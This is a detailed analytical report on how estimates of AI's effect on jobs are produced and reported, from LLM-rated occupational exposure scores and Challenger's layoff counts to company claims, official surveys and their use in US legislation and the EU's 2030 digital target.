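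The researchers' checks don't test the 11.7% figure itself. The first used the technology-only index behind the 2.2% figure. They sorted the states into three groups, once by exposure on that index and once by how much people there used Claude, and 69% of states fell into the same group both times. In the second check, they found that their skill profiles identify most of the career moves people commonly make. This is evidence that the profiles describe occupations well, but not that AI can do the work.

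### Nearly 100 million American jobs

In October 2025, Democratic staff on the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, working for Senator Bernie Sanders, published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rate whether AI or machines could automate each of 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations within ten years. The possible ratings were fully, partially, only with a person involved, or not at all. The staff then calculated a score for each occupation, giving core tasks double weight, as Eloundou and colleagues had.

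They then converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced, multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and reached a total of 97 million. They give no formula for the conversion, even though it turns a judgement about tasks into a forecast of job losses. The conversion does not account for workers who use the saved time to do more, such as a nurse who sees more patients.

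The results are more precise than the method can support. The staff list 3,310,372 lost jobs for fast food and counter workers, or 89% of the jobs in that occupation, and 1,309,563 for registered nurses, or 40%. The total of 97 million is nearly two thirds of the 151 million workers in Project Iceberg's model. The staff acknowledge that no one knows what will happen and that the analysis has "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT".

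### How "exposed" became "lost"

Within three days of the Goldman economists' paper, dated 26 March 2023, some coverage had dropped the qualifications from its jobs figure. On 29 March, the human resources association SHRM, in *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block?* (2023), reported that 300 million jobs "could be eliminated". The same day, SiliconANGLE's *Goldman Sachs report says AI could put 300 million jobs at risk* (2023) described AI as "automating about 300 million jobs over the next decade". Hatzius and colleagues had given no date for the 300 million. Their ten-year period applies to a separate estimate of productivity growth, and it starts only when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI.

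Silicon Republic's *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts* changed "expose" to "replace" in the headline and to "lost" in the text. Goldman's economists share some of the blame, because they also wrote that generative AI could "substitute up to one-fourth of current work". Two and a half years later, the staff of the Senate HELP Committee wrote that Goldman Sachs had predicted the worldwide loss of "300 million full-time jobs to automation". The quotation is close to the original, but the staff replaced "expose the equivalent of" with "loss".

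Reporters had less to distort in the Senate figure because the staff had already put "destroy" in their report's title. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) mentioned early on that the analysis came from ChatGPT. Sen. Bernie Sanders' press release, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, opened with the claim that AI and automation "could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs".

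### What happens when the credit for software changes

Like the clerk's score, the national count of exposed workers depends heavily on δ. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) recalculated the 2023 scores with different values of δ and counted US workers in occupations with exposure above 50%. They also had seven AI models with freely downloadable weights re-rate the tasks, and gave the models recent news and research about AI and facts about each occupation's working conditions.

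| Credit for tasks that need extra software (δ) | Exposed workers, GPT-4's 2023 labels | Exposed workers, seven models' 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

In the 2023 column, the same labels put the exposed share of the workforce anywhere from about 4% to 57%, depending on δ, the weight given to tasks that need software or image tools. Estimates based on the new labels vary less because the seven models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in that class, whereas GPT-4 had put 41% there. Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot settle the right value of δ, because choosing it means deciding how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today.

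The statement that "36 million workers are exposed" is therefore almost meaningless unless it comes with the credit and the cut-off used. It can be tempting to quote a high estimate. Senate staff, citing the 2024 published version of Eloundou and colleagues, said that 46% of jobs have more than half their tasks affected, a figure near the top of the range.

### Raters disagree

In the 2023 study, human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of labels for direct exposure. But both gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, so two raters assigning it at random at that rate would have agreed about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 labels for direct exposure was only 0.22, though it was 0.65 when tasks that need extra software also counted as fully exposed.

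Exposure estimates also vary with the AI model that produces them. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the same tasks and instructions. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models fell as low as 57%. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports, for example, that GPT-4 had rated economists' work 10% exposed, while GPT-5 rated it just over 50% and Claude 80%. Progress in AI since 2023 might explain the rise from 10% to 50%, but not the gap of about 30 points between the two newer models.

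Indices based on different ideas of automation can disagree about which workers are most exposed. According to *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), earlier measures of computerisation found the greatest risk among lower-paid workers in routine jobs, while recent measures of AI capability find the most exposure in analytical, administrative and managerial work. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) presents a new index that is negatively correlated with several from before the era of language models.

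### Whether the scores match actual use

Mouchel and colleagues compared the 2023 scores with records of how people use Claude and found a respectable correlation of 0.64 across 756 occupations. The scores are much less accurate for individual tasks than they first appear. Given one task for which people use Claude noticeably and one for which they don't, the scores rank the first higher about 77% of the time. When GPT-4 had labelled both tasks as exposed, that falls to 54%, barely better than chance.

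The comparison also favours the 2023 scores, because Anthropic used them to build its measure of usage. It sets usage to zero for any task GPT-4 rated as not exposed, however often people use Claude for it. The comparison therefore can't show the 2023 scores missing a task that people use AI for, but it can show the new labels doing so. Among the tasks GPT-4 considered exposed, the new labels distinguish better, ranking 64 to 67 pairs in 100 correctly.

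Exposure estimates may match AI use partly because they also track computer use in general. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) examines a survey of 5,762 workers in which those in more exposed occupations were more likely to report using AI. The link shrank by about a third when the analysis controlled for other technology the workers used on the job.

People may still use AI for a task with a low exposure score, because the 2023 definition requires AI to halve the time the task takes. In mid-2026, workers reported saving about 21 minutes for each hour they spent using AI. Work that would have taken 81 minutes therefore took 60, a cut of roughly a quarter, so much ordinary use of AI would not meet the definition. In one version of Mouchel and colleagues' index, nearly a quarter of the tasks with recorded Claude use have zero exposure. Many of these tasks include some drafting or record-keeping,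 but most of the time goes to other work.

### Whether the scores predict employment

Researchers also use the scores to look for AI's effect on jobs by comparing employment trends in more and less exposed occupations. The result can depend on which model produced the scores. When Yin and colleagues ran the same analysis of US counties with different models' scores, they found a statistically significant fall in employment with one set and a rise too small to distinguish from zero with another. The estimated effect on individual workers varied by a factor of 2.4.

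Other studies conflict too. Chopra and colleagues cite payroll records in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to others. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers the whole story* reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no evidence of an effect on employment or wages. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls current research of this kind inconclusive.

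Adding usage data seems to improve exposure scores. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) weighted the 2023 scores by what people do with Claude. The combined measure was related to the US government's projections of employment by occupation, but the 2023 scores alone were not. Those projections are forecasts, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with what later happened to jobs.

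### Old scores and newer AI

The 2023 scores are based on AI that is now far out of date. When Eloundou and colleagues collected their labels, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 models, and direct exposure covered text and code but not images. Mouchel and colleagues asked about a system that can plan, browse the web and work in office software through the employee's own accounts. Some tasks that needed extra software in 2023 no longer do, and six of the seven models they used rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had. At δ = 0, the number of exposed workers rose from 5.5 million to 13.9 million.

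At half credit the total rose only slightly, from 36.2 million to 39.0 million, but this is weak evidence that exposure has stood still. The count was 69.0 million when the same seven models rated the tasks without being given the news, the facts about working conditions or an instruction to find the step that takes most of the time. The models were also fairly small, each running on a single graphics chip, and may underrate what the best systems can do. The 2023 figures are probably too low for the end of 2026, though the studies so far can't establish by how much.

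### What defenders claim for the scores

People who defend the scores, including some who also criticise them, see them as a way to rank occupations. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, Yin argues for keeping the scores because they indicate where AI's abilities are advancing fastest, and recommends that researchers publish a range of estimates instead of a single number. The scores also provided a ranking in 2023, before there were usage records to study. Records of one company's product can miss occupations that rely on specialised tools, as many lawyers do.

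Mouchel and colleagues built a new index using news articles, extra models and adjustments, but it barely improved on the list that GPT-4 had produced three years earlier. The version adjusted to Claude usage ranked occupations in nearly the same order as the 2023 scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Every version they tested matched the order of occupations by Claude use about equally well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.70.

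The ranking is less reliable for individual occupations. Court reporters fell from 96% exposed to 21% in the adjusted index, while paralegals rose from 53% to 86%. If δ is 0, the rank correlation between the old and new lists drops to 0.54, so even the overall ranking depends partly on how much weight the index gives to software.

The scores may also measure something other than exposure to AI. *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* concludes that the 2023 approach and another popular index largely capture how much of a job is mental work. Defenders can reply that the scores should capture this, since language models mostly do mental work. The overlap between mental work and AI exposure is a bigger problem for studies of employment. If jobs in high-scoring occupations disappear, the scores can't show whether the cause was AI, other software or a change in remote work.

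## Counts of jobs cut or replaced because of AI

News stories about jobs lost to AI, as opposed to jobs exposed to it, usually cite figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that companies hire to help dismissed staff find new work. By its count, US employers cited AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total. This count relies on the reasons employers give, and legal notices, a Census Bureau question and payroll records each give different results.

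### How Challenger arrives at its number

Every month Challenger adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and breaks them down by industry, state and reason. Each cut counts in the month it is announced, even if it happens much later. Challenger takes the reason from the employer and doesn't verify it, as Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) points out.

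Each cut is apparently counted under a single reason. In November, employers attributed 25,107 cuts to market and economic conditions and 20,992 to AI. The article adds the two to get 61% of the month's total, which would count some cuts twice if a cut could be listed under both reasons. If a company has weak sales and is also installing AI, each of its cuts would therefore be counted under only one of those reasons.

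In *Challenger Report*, Blumenfeld (2026) puts total job cuts announced in November at 75,321, up 71% from October. Cuts attributed to AI rose to more than 16 times October's 1,265. Earlier totals come from Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), and the figures for the months in between are calculated by subtraction.

| Months of 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
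|---|---|---|---|
| January–July | 477,033 | 112,713 | 24% |
| August–October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

A series that goes from 24% to 6% to 28% within a year depends on a few large announcements. Employers attributed 142 cuts to AI in December 2025, going by the difference between two of Challenger's running totals. A single month's figure, high or low, is therefore weak evidence of the trend.

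The yearly figures are steadier, but AI's share rose both because more cuts were attributed to AI and because total cuts fell. AI accounted for under 5% of announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2025 and 21% in the same months of 2026. Cuts attributed to AI grew 2.6-fold from 54,694, while the total fell by 41%. Had the total stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12%. More than half of the fall in the total came from government, where announced cuts dropped by 92% from around 300,000 as a wave of cuts ended.

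*List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (Duarte, 2025), a running tally on a commercial website, had counted more than 170,000 people affected in 2026 by 2 October. Challenger's total to the end of September was about 120,000. The website uses a different rule from Challenger's. It includes layoffs where company disclosures, earnings calls or press reports name AI or automation as a driver, and automation covers more than AI.

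### One company's plan for 2030

Most of November's AI total probably came from Procter & Gamble (P&G), which makes Tide and Pampers. Consumer products led all industries that month with 16,807 job cuts, the sector's highest monthly figure since at least 2012. On 19 November, P&G told investors that it would shrink its product-supply workforce, which covers manufacturing and logistics, by 20% to 30% by 2030.

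P&G gave no number of jobs, and Challenger's report doesn't include the number it used, so journalists worked out their own. Sellers (2026), in *P&G's automation push puts up to 30% of supply jobs at risk*, starts from the 49% of P&G's 104,000 employees who work in manufacturing. trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026) cites an earlier company filing that put staff in the affected areas at 52,000 people across 35 countries. World Socialist Web Site's *Procter & Gamble to cut 20 to 30 percent of product supply* (2026) gives a higher base of about 65,000.

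| Source | Workers in product supply | Jobs lost at 20% | Jobs lost at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | about 51,000 | about 10,000 | about 15,000 |
| trend.at | 52,000 | 10,400 | 15,600 |
| World Socialist Web Site | about 65,000 | 13,000 | 19,500 |

Puri (2026), in *More Than 7,600 Workers Hit by Pre-Thanksgiving Layoff Announcements*, gives an even lower figure of "up to 7,000". This looks like a mix-up with P&G's June 2025 plan to cut up to 7,000 jobs outside manufacturing.

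Challenger's other totals narrow the range. It can't have used 19,500, which is more than the whole sector's cuts. Its total for Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 cuts in November 2025 to 15,790 a year later, so Challenger seems to have counted the worldwide plan in the company's home state. If it used 15,600 (30% of 52,000), that would leave 190 cuts for every other employer in Ohio, while 13,000 would leave 2,790. Using 10,400 would leave 5,390, nearly four times the state's entire total a year before, which is possible but less likely.

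If Challenger counted between 13,000 and 15,600 P&G jobs and attributed all of them to AI, P&G accounted for 62% to 74% of November's AI total. The second assumption is fairly safe, because insurance and technology companies together announced only 12,660 cuts. Even if AI was the stated reason for all of those, more than 8,000 of the AI cuts came from other industries. Without P&G, the AI total would be roughly 5,400 to 8,000, still four to six times October's figure. The insurer Allstate, which also cited AI, presumably accounts for some of the remainder. Over the year, leaving out P&G lowers AI's share of all cuts only from 21% to about 19%.

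The plan's effect on a count of American jobs lost to AI is harder to estimate, because many of the jobs are in other countries and the target includes contractors. Spread evenly over four years, 15,600 cuts would come to about 325 a month, and ordinary departures could cover some of them.

The technology also differs from what most readers picture when they hear "AI". P&G describes factories that run unattended, such as a Gillette plant in Berlin with an unstaffed four-hour night shift, and machines that load trucks and pick products in warehouses. Software plans and connects this work, but much of it is robotics. In 2025 Challenger still had a separate category for "technological update", and it could reasonably have counted a project like this one there.

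P&G also has motives other than automation. The cuts are part of a long-running effort to lower supply-chain costs, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026). Sellers reports that P&G expects higher commodity prices to cost it about $1.4 billion after tax this financial year.

### A legal form with no ticks

In March 2025, New York State added a checkbox to the form employers must file before a mass layoff, asking whether technological innovation or automation was a reason. None of the roughly 160 employers that filed notices in the first year ticked it.

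The New York result contradicts Challenger less than it seems to, because Challenger counts jobs and the New York result counts employers. If 5% of employers that lay people off did so because of automation, the chance of finding none among 160 of them would be 0.95^160, or about 1 in 3,700. If the rate were 1%, the chance would be about 1 in 5. A few large companies account for most of the job cuts that Challenger lists under AI, so a rate of 1% isn't absurd, especially for 2025, when AI's share of announced cuts was under 5%. The New York result is therefore good evidence against frequent AI layoffs there in that first year, if the employers answered candidly, but poor evidence about the autumn of 2026, when the cuts attributed to AI had more than doubled.

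The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses the more general question of how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports both sets of answers.

| When the Bureau asked | AI raised employment | AI lowered employment | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023–February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025–February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

The percentages in the table are almost certainly shares of the firms that use AI. Multiplying them by the share of firms that used it, about 5% in the first round and 18% in the second, gives rates for all employers. On that basis, the share of employers whose staff shrank because of AI rose from about 0.13% to 0.36%, or one in 280, and the share whose staff grew because of it rose from 0.14% to 0.41%. Although the percentages in the table fell, the number of firms reporting each effect nearly tripled.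 Between the two rounds the Bureau widened its definition of AI use, which probably brought in many firms that use AI lightly.

In the same supplement, 10% of firms using AI reported that it had taken over a task an employee used to do, and 11% that it did something nobody had done before. Among the firms where AI had replaced tasks, the share that had handed over "a large number" rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years, and "a moderate number" from 13% to 22%. So about 3% of all firms using AI had handed over at least a moderate number of tasks, close to the 2.0% that reported a smaller workforce.

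The Bureau asked whether employment rose or fell, but not by how much, so a firm that lost one clerk counts the same as one that lost a thousand. The answers also end in February 2026, before most of the cuts that Challenger attributes to AI this year.

### Reasons to say AI and reasons not to

A chief executive who has to explain a layoff to investors has a motive to mention AI, because cutting staff to adopt new technology sounds like foresight. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, told Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, that the executive would otherwise have to admit to having mismanaged the company. In the same article, the consultancy Oxford Economics suspects some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the real cause may be that they hired too many people earlier. Critics call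 this AI washing.

P&G presented its cuts at an investor day, where this motive applies, as part of a plan to save up to $10 billion. One strategist quoted by Sellers wondered how much of the savings would be new efficiency and how much would only offset higher energy and freight costs.

Other employers have reasons not to mention AI when they cut jobs. Amazon announced 16,000 cuts in January 2026, bringing its total since October 2025 to more than 30,000. It was investing heavily in AI at the time, but it blamed bureaucracy for the cuts. That may be true, but a company that sells AI services and employs many people has little to gain from telling its staff that software is replacing them. Employers have even less reason to cite AI on a government form. Ticking the automation box in New York brings them no reward and creates a record that unions, lawyers and reporters can use. They can also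 leave the box blank without lying, by treating restructuring as the reason for the cuts and AI as the means.

FAI's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) concludes that companies' own reports can't be taken at face value in either direction. Investor announcements probably overstate AI's part in job cuts, and the New York form probably understates it. No one has measured how large either bias is, and researchers can't remove them by averaging the two sources.

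### What a count of cuts leaves out

Employers don't announce it or file a notice when they stop replacing people who leave. The firms in Raymond and Dillon's study of Copilot hired fewer technical staff without losing more of them, so even a complete count of layoffs there would have missed the change. This is the most serious gap in layoff counts, because not hiring is cheaper and quieter than firing.

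The count also misses effects on other companies. FAI describes an early adopter that takes customers from a rival, which then has to shrink and would truthfully blame competition. The count leaves out new firms and new kinds of job, and Challenger's figures for hiring plans don't fill the gap. Employers had announced plans to hire 678,188 people by the end of November, up 36% on 2025, but about 72% of those jobs were seasonal.

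Counts can also include jobs cut in anticipation of automation, as at P&G. Luc Reynaert, its head of product supply, told investors that unattended operations could raise productivity by up to 20% by 2030. If output stayed the same, a 20% gain would let the company do the work with about 17% fewer people (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83), which is less than even the lower end of the planned cut. Warehouse automation, for which P&G expects a 35% gain in its European distribution centres, may account for the rest, as may cuts unrelated to technology. Challenger counted the whole cut in November 2026, when most of the machines that are supposed to justify it weren't yet running.

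### "The work of 700 agents"

Some companies say their AI does the work of a certain number of people but don't mention layoffs. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made the best-known claim of this kind in February 2024. It announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents.

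Klarna counted the conversations its assistant handled and converted them into the work of 700 agents, but the announcement didn't include the calculation. That works out to about 3,300 conversations a month per agent, or roughly 20 an hour. Klarna also said that customers now finished in under two minutes, compared with 11 minutes before. An agent who took 11 minutes and dealt with one customer at a time could handle five or six an hour, and at that rate the assistant was doing the work of about 2,600 people. The figure of 700 makes sense if agents handle several chats at once, or if the assistant took the easy questions. The claim is therefore not obviously inflated, but its size depends on an assumption that outsiders can't see.

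The 700 were also not people whom Klarna had dismissed. Outside contractors employed most of its customer service agents, so cutting contract agents would not have reduced Klarna's own headcount. It did fall, from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, largely because the company stopped replacing people who left.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. Many journalists described this as AI failing and people getting their jobs back. But that November Klarna claimed that its AI was doing the work of 853 agents, more than it had claimed before. The rehiring and the higher figure are compatible, because a company can route more conversations to AI and also hire people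 for the ones that AI handles badly.

In September 2025 Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said on a podcast that he had reduced the customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed "less heads". Headlines reported this as 4,000 layoffs. Salesforce then explained that its AI agents had reduced the number of support cases, that it no longer needed to fill support vacancies, and that it had moved hundreds of people into other departments such as sales.

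The 4,000 is the change in the size of one department. It includes people who left and weren't replaced, people who changed jobs within the company, and possibly some who were dismissed, but Salesforce didn't give the split. The "hundreds" of transfers leave most of the 4,000 unexplained. Benioff's figure is a better measure than a layoff count of how much support work had moved away from people, as long as customers still got the help they needed. It is a bad measure of how many people lost their jobs. Unlike Klarna, Salesforce also sells the agents it used.

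### Payroll and household records

Official statistics can show whether job losses are rising, whatever employers say about the cause. At the end of November 2026, job losses mostly weren't rising. *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added* (Horsley and Martin, 2026) reports that new applications for unemployment benefits had fallen to their lowest level in decades. *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) puts the number at 181,000, the lowest since 1969.

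That one-week number exceeds all the cuts that Challenger attributes to AI over eleven months. Even if all those cuts had been real, immediate and in the United States, the claims figures would barely have moved. Low claims therefore rule out a wave of layoffs but not a count as small as Challenger's.

Hiring looks weaker. Payrolls fell by 6,000 jobs in November, after growing by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). Unemployment was 4.0%. AI could produce this combination of few layoffs and little hiring by letting firms manage without new recruits, but so could uncertainty over trade policy or a slowdown after the pandemic hiring boom, both of which Gimbel mentions.

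The Yale Budget Lab looks for AI's effect on jobs by tracking the mix of occupations Americans work in and how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stay unemployed. If AI were wiping out some kinds of work, the mix should change unusually fast and those people should take longer to find new jobs. As of the edition Rogelberg reported in February 2026, neither had happened, and the Budget Lab described the overall picture as one of stability. In October, Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, said of the idea that AI was replacing workers en masse, "we are not seeing that in the labor data."

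The strongest evidence on the other side is the 13% relative fall in young workers' employment that Chopra and colleagues cite. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported it in August 2025, using records since late 2022 from ADP, the largest US payroll company. A revision that November put the fall at 16%. Experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The researchers' explanation is that AI more easily replaces the textbook knowledge a graduate brings than the know-how that comes with years on the job.

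The main dispute is whether AI caused the decline, which began around the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared and few companies had put it to use. Interest rates had risen sharply that year, and technology firms, which employ many young programmers, were shedding staff after a hiring spree. Critics argue that these shocks would produce the same pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer by comparing workers inside the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that hits the whole firm equally. But firms often respond to a bad year by cutting junior programmers first, and the comparison can't rule that out. Their case also rests on exposure scores, which can't fully separate AI from other changes in office jobs.

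The two findings conflict less than the headlines about them. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up 10% of the workforce and a fifth of them are in the most exposed occupations, that fifth is 2% of all workers. A 16% fall in their number would cut total employment by about 0.3%. A change that small over three years would not be noticeable in the Yale measure of the occupational mix, but it would still be about half a million jobs, more than twice the 214,218 cuts that Challenger has linked to AI since 2023.

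The Yale test of unemployment also misses graduates who haven't yet found a first job, because it follows people whose previous job was exposed to AI. Payroll records do show the shortage of new recruits, but only among ADP's clients. Both studies describe the labour market before the stronger models of 2026. Gimbel expects the next real test to come with a recession, because companies under pressure have more reason to reorganise around a new technology than companies that are only holding back on hiring.

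## How these figures enter laws, hearings and official targets

In December 2025, the Office of Representative Foushee's *Congressional Report into AI's Impact on American Jobs* (2025) presented Challenger's count of announced job cuts as jobs already lost. It put "54,694 jobs lost in 2025" at the top of its takeaways, but that number is Challenger's total of announced cuts attributed to AI by the end of November. An announced cut can still be years away. The same report, for example, lists 4,000 to 6,000 jobs that HP expects to cut by its 2028 financial year.

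The staff of Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, also name 14 companies with "significant layoffs linked to AI restructuring". Their lowest figures for 13 of these add up to about 120,000 jobs, more than twice the 54,694. For the 14th, Lenovo, they give only a percentage. UPS accounts for nearly 48,000 of the total, which the staff themselves attribute to a turnaround plan. The cuts at Meta and Google fell on people who worked on AI, so they are poor evidence of AI replacing anyone.

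The claim about failed pilots changed too. Foushee's office wrote that 95% of the pilots MIT studied "never moved beyond the testing phase", citing a Forbes article in its notes instead of the study. By the MIT group's numbers, about one in four organisations that piloted a business AI system put it into production, so the failure rate by this definition was closer to 75%.

A third figure reached Congress without a named source. According to Foushee's office, "industry leaders" predict that AI may eliminate up to half of entry-level jobs over the next decade. The notes don't identify these leaders, but the closest match is a warning from Dario Amodei of Anthropic in May 2025. The Democratic staff of the Senate HELP Committee reported it fairly precisely, writing that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar work within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Foushee's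 version omits "white-collar", which extends the prediction to shops and warehouses, but it also lengthens the period to ten years, which makes the prediction milder.

Arguing for a bill to count AI layoffs, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said that "experts project" unemployment of up to 10% to 20% within five years, as quoted by Giella (2026) in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. Those numbers came from a warning by one executive, Amodei. Unemployment of 4.0% in November 2026 doesn't refute the warning, since its five-year period runs to 2030.

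The HELP staff were less consistent about their own figure of nearly 100 million jobs, which they got by asking ChatGPT to rate tasks. In their summary they wrote that AI and automation "could replace" that many and called this "one potential future", but their table of occupations lists the job totals under "Number of Jobs Replaced", with no "could". Their main proposals are a 32-hour week, worker ownership of a fifth of large companies' stock and a tax on robots. Much of the argument for these rests on decades of productivity growth that didn't reach wages, so most of it would hold even if the true figure were 10 million.

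### Small effects as a case for restraint

Opponents of strong rules rely on evidence that AI has so far changed employment little, or that it will add jobs on balance. Walton, a partner at Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, testified to the House Committee on Education and Workforce on 3 February (*Artificial Intelligence in the American Workplace*, 2026). According to the firm's *What Responsible AI Use Means for Employers*, he told members that AI would probably create more jobs than it displaces, that employers should govern their own use of it, and that Congress shouldn't go too far.

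The Census Bureau was collecting relevant evidence that same week. In its supplement, slightly more firms said AI had raised their employment than said it had lowered it. This weakly supports Walton's position, but the supplement counts firms instead of jobs, so it can't show whether AI created more jobs than it displaced.

A figure from the same supplement came up at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 29 July. In written testimony, Liya Palagashvili, who runs the Labor Policy Project at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, wrote that "about 95 percent of AI-using firms report no change in total employment." She preserved the figure's meaning by keeping the words "AI-using", though the survey answers were by then at least five months old.

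Palagashvili asked the senators for better measurement, though someone could quote that sentence to argue that Congress need do nothing. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports her narrower conclusion that early evidence "does not yet show broad AI-driven employment loss" and that the data on young workers fit slower hiring better than layoffs. The 95% is weak evidence against slower hiring, because a manager who took on one fewer trainee than usual may well report no change.

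Her employer, the Mercatus Center, had also been careful with adoption rates. A Mercatus paper on AI data gives both the firm-weighted rate for AI-related technologies in 2018 (under 6%) and the employment-weighted rate (just over 18%). A legislator who quoted only the second figure could make AI look three times as common as one who quoted only the first.

### Europe's 75% target

In 2022 the European Union set a target in law that at least 75% of enterprises should have taken up "one or more" of cloud computing, big data and AI by 2030. A firm that never uses AI can therefore count towards the target.

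*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1353* (2023) defines what counts as using cloud computing, AI and big data. A firm uses cloud computing if it has at least one service from a list that includes online accounting software, customer-management software and security software. It uses AI if it has at least one AI technology. In 2024 the European Commission broadened the big data test to count any data analytics, whether the firm does it or pays someone else to. The numbers come from Eurostat's survey, which leaves out firms with fewer than ten staff, although the law refers simply to enterprises.

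The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) tracks the combined measure and each technology separately.

| What counts | Share of enterprises, 2025 | Forecast for 2030 | When the share reaches 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three | 63.2% | 71.5% | 2033 |
| Cloud computing | 46.7% | 60.6% | 2040 at the earliest |
| Data analytics | 39.9% | 51.9% | 2047 |
| AI | 20.0% | 54.3% | 2035 at the earliest |

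Under the legal definition, the EU is about 12 points short of its target. Officials often describe the gap as 55 points, which counts AI use alone. The Commission's report refers to "the target of 75% of enterprises using AI", but the law contains no such target. The Digital Decade Board's *A common orientation for the Review of the Digital Decade Policy Programme* (2026) repeats the error by comparing AI uptake of 19.9% with a "75% target". The Board is a group of member states' representatives that advises the Commission on the programme.

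How officials read the target can affect government spending. Member states reported €10.9 billion of measures to spread AI, cloud computing or data analytics, of which about €1.4 billion went to measures aimed specifically at AI. An official who believes the law requires 75% of firms to use AI has a reason to shift money towards AI, even though the law's wording means that subsidies for accounting software could also meet the target.

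The EU would reach its 75% target without one more firm using AI if 12 in every 100 firms bought an online accounting package, having used none of the three technologies before. Counting all cloud services could also add up to six points to the combined measure, half the shortfall. The Commission's list leaves out email and file storage, so only 46.7% of enterprises count as cloud users, though about 53% pay for some kind of cloud service. A stricter definition of AI use would lower the AI figure. If Eurostat counted only AI used in production, as the Census Bureau once did, it would fall from 20% to about 4%.

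The deadline may move as well. The law required the Commission to review the targets by 30 June 2026. In an opinion adopted on 29 June, the Board supported extending the programme to at least 2035 while keeping its ambition high. The Commission forecasts that the combined measure will reach 75% in 2033, so the target would be missed under the current deadline but met under a 2035 one, even if firms did nothing differently. The Board also wants more attention to actual use and suggests that firms could assess their own ability to use cloud services, which would replace a count of services with self-assessment.

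The Commission's forecasts could easily be too low. Its AI forecast implies growth of about seven percentage points a year, close to the 6.5 points of 2025, while the rate in Britain's government survey doubled from 16% to 32% in about a year. For the combined measure, the Commission assumed that uptake would grow as fast as cloud computing, which is growing far more slowly than AI. However, many firms that adopt AI already use the cloud, so they don't add to the combined total.

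### Making employers report

American legislators have mostly responded to weak figures by proposing to collect better ones. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, counts six bills on AI and work in Congress in the year to 15 March 2026, aimed mainly at better data and more training. The best known is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, from Hawley and the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner. "Good policy starts with good data," Warner said in his office's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), and Hawley cited the 10% to 20% forecast in support of the bill.

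| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would collect |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notice | In force since March 2025 | Whether technological innovation or automation was a reason for a mass layoff |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed by the legislature in June 2026 | Yearly reports on AI's effects from firms with more than 50 staff |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Whether staff cuts are connected to AI or other technological change |
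| California's SB 951 | Signed in September 2026, in force from July 2027 | Notice of mass layoffs, relocations or terminations caused by AI, with a public summary every quarter |
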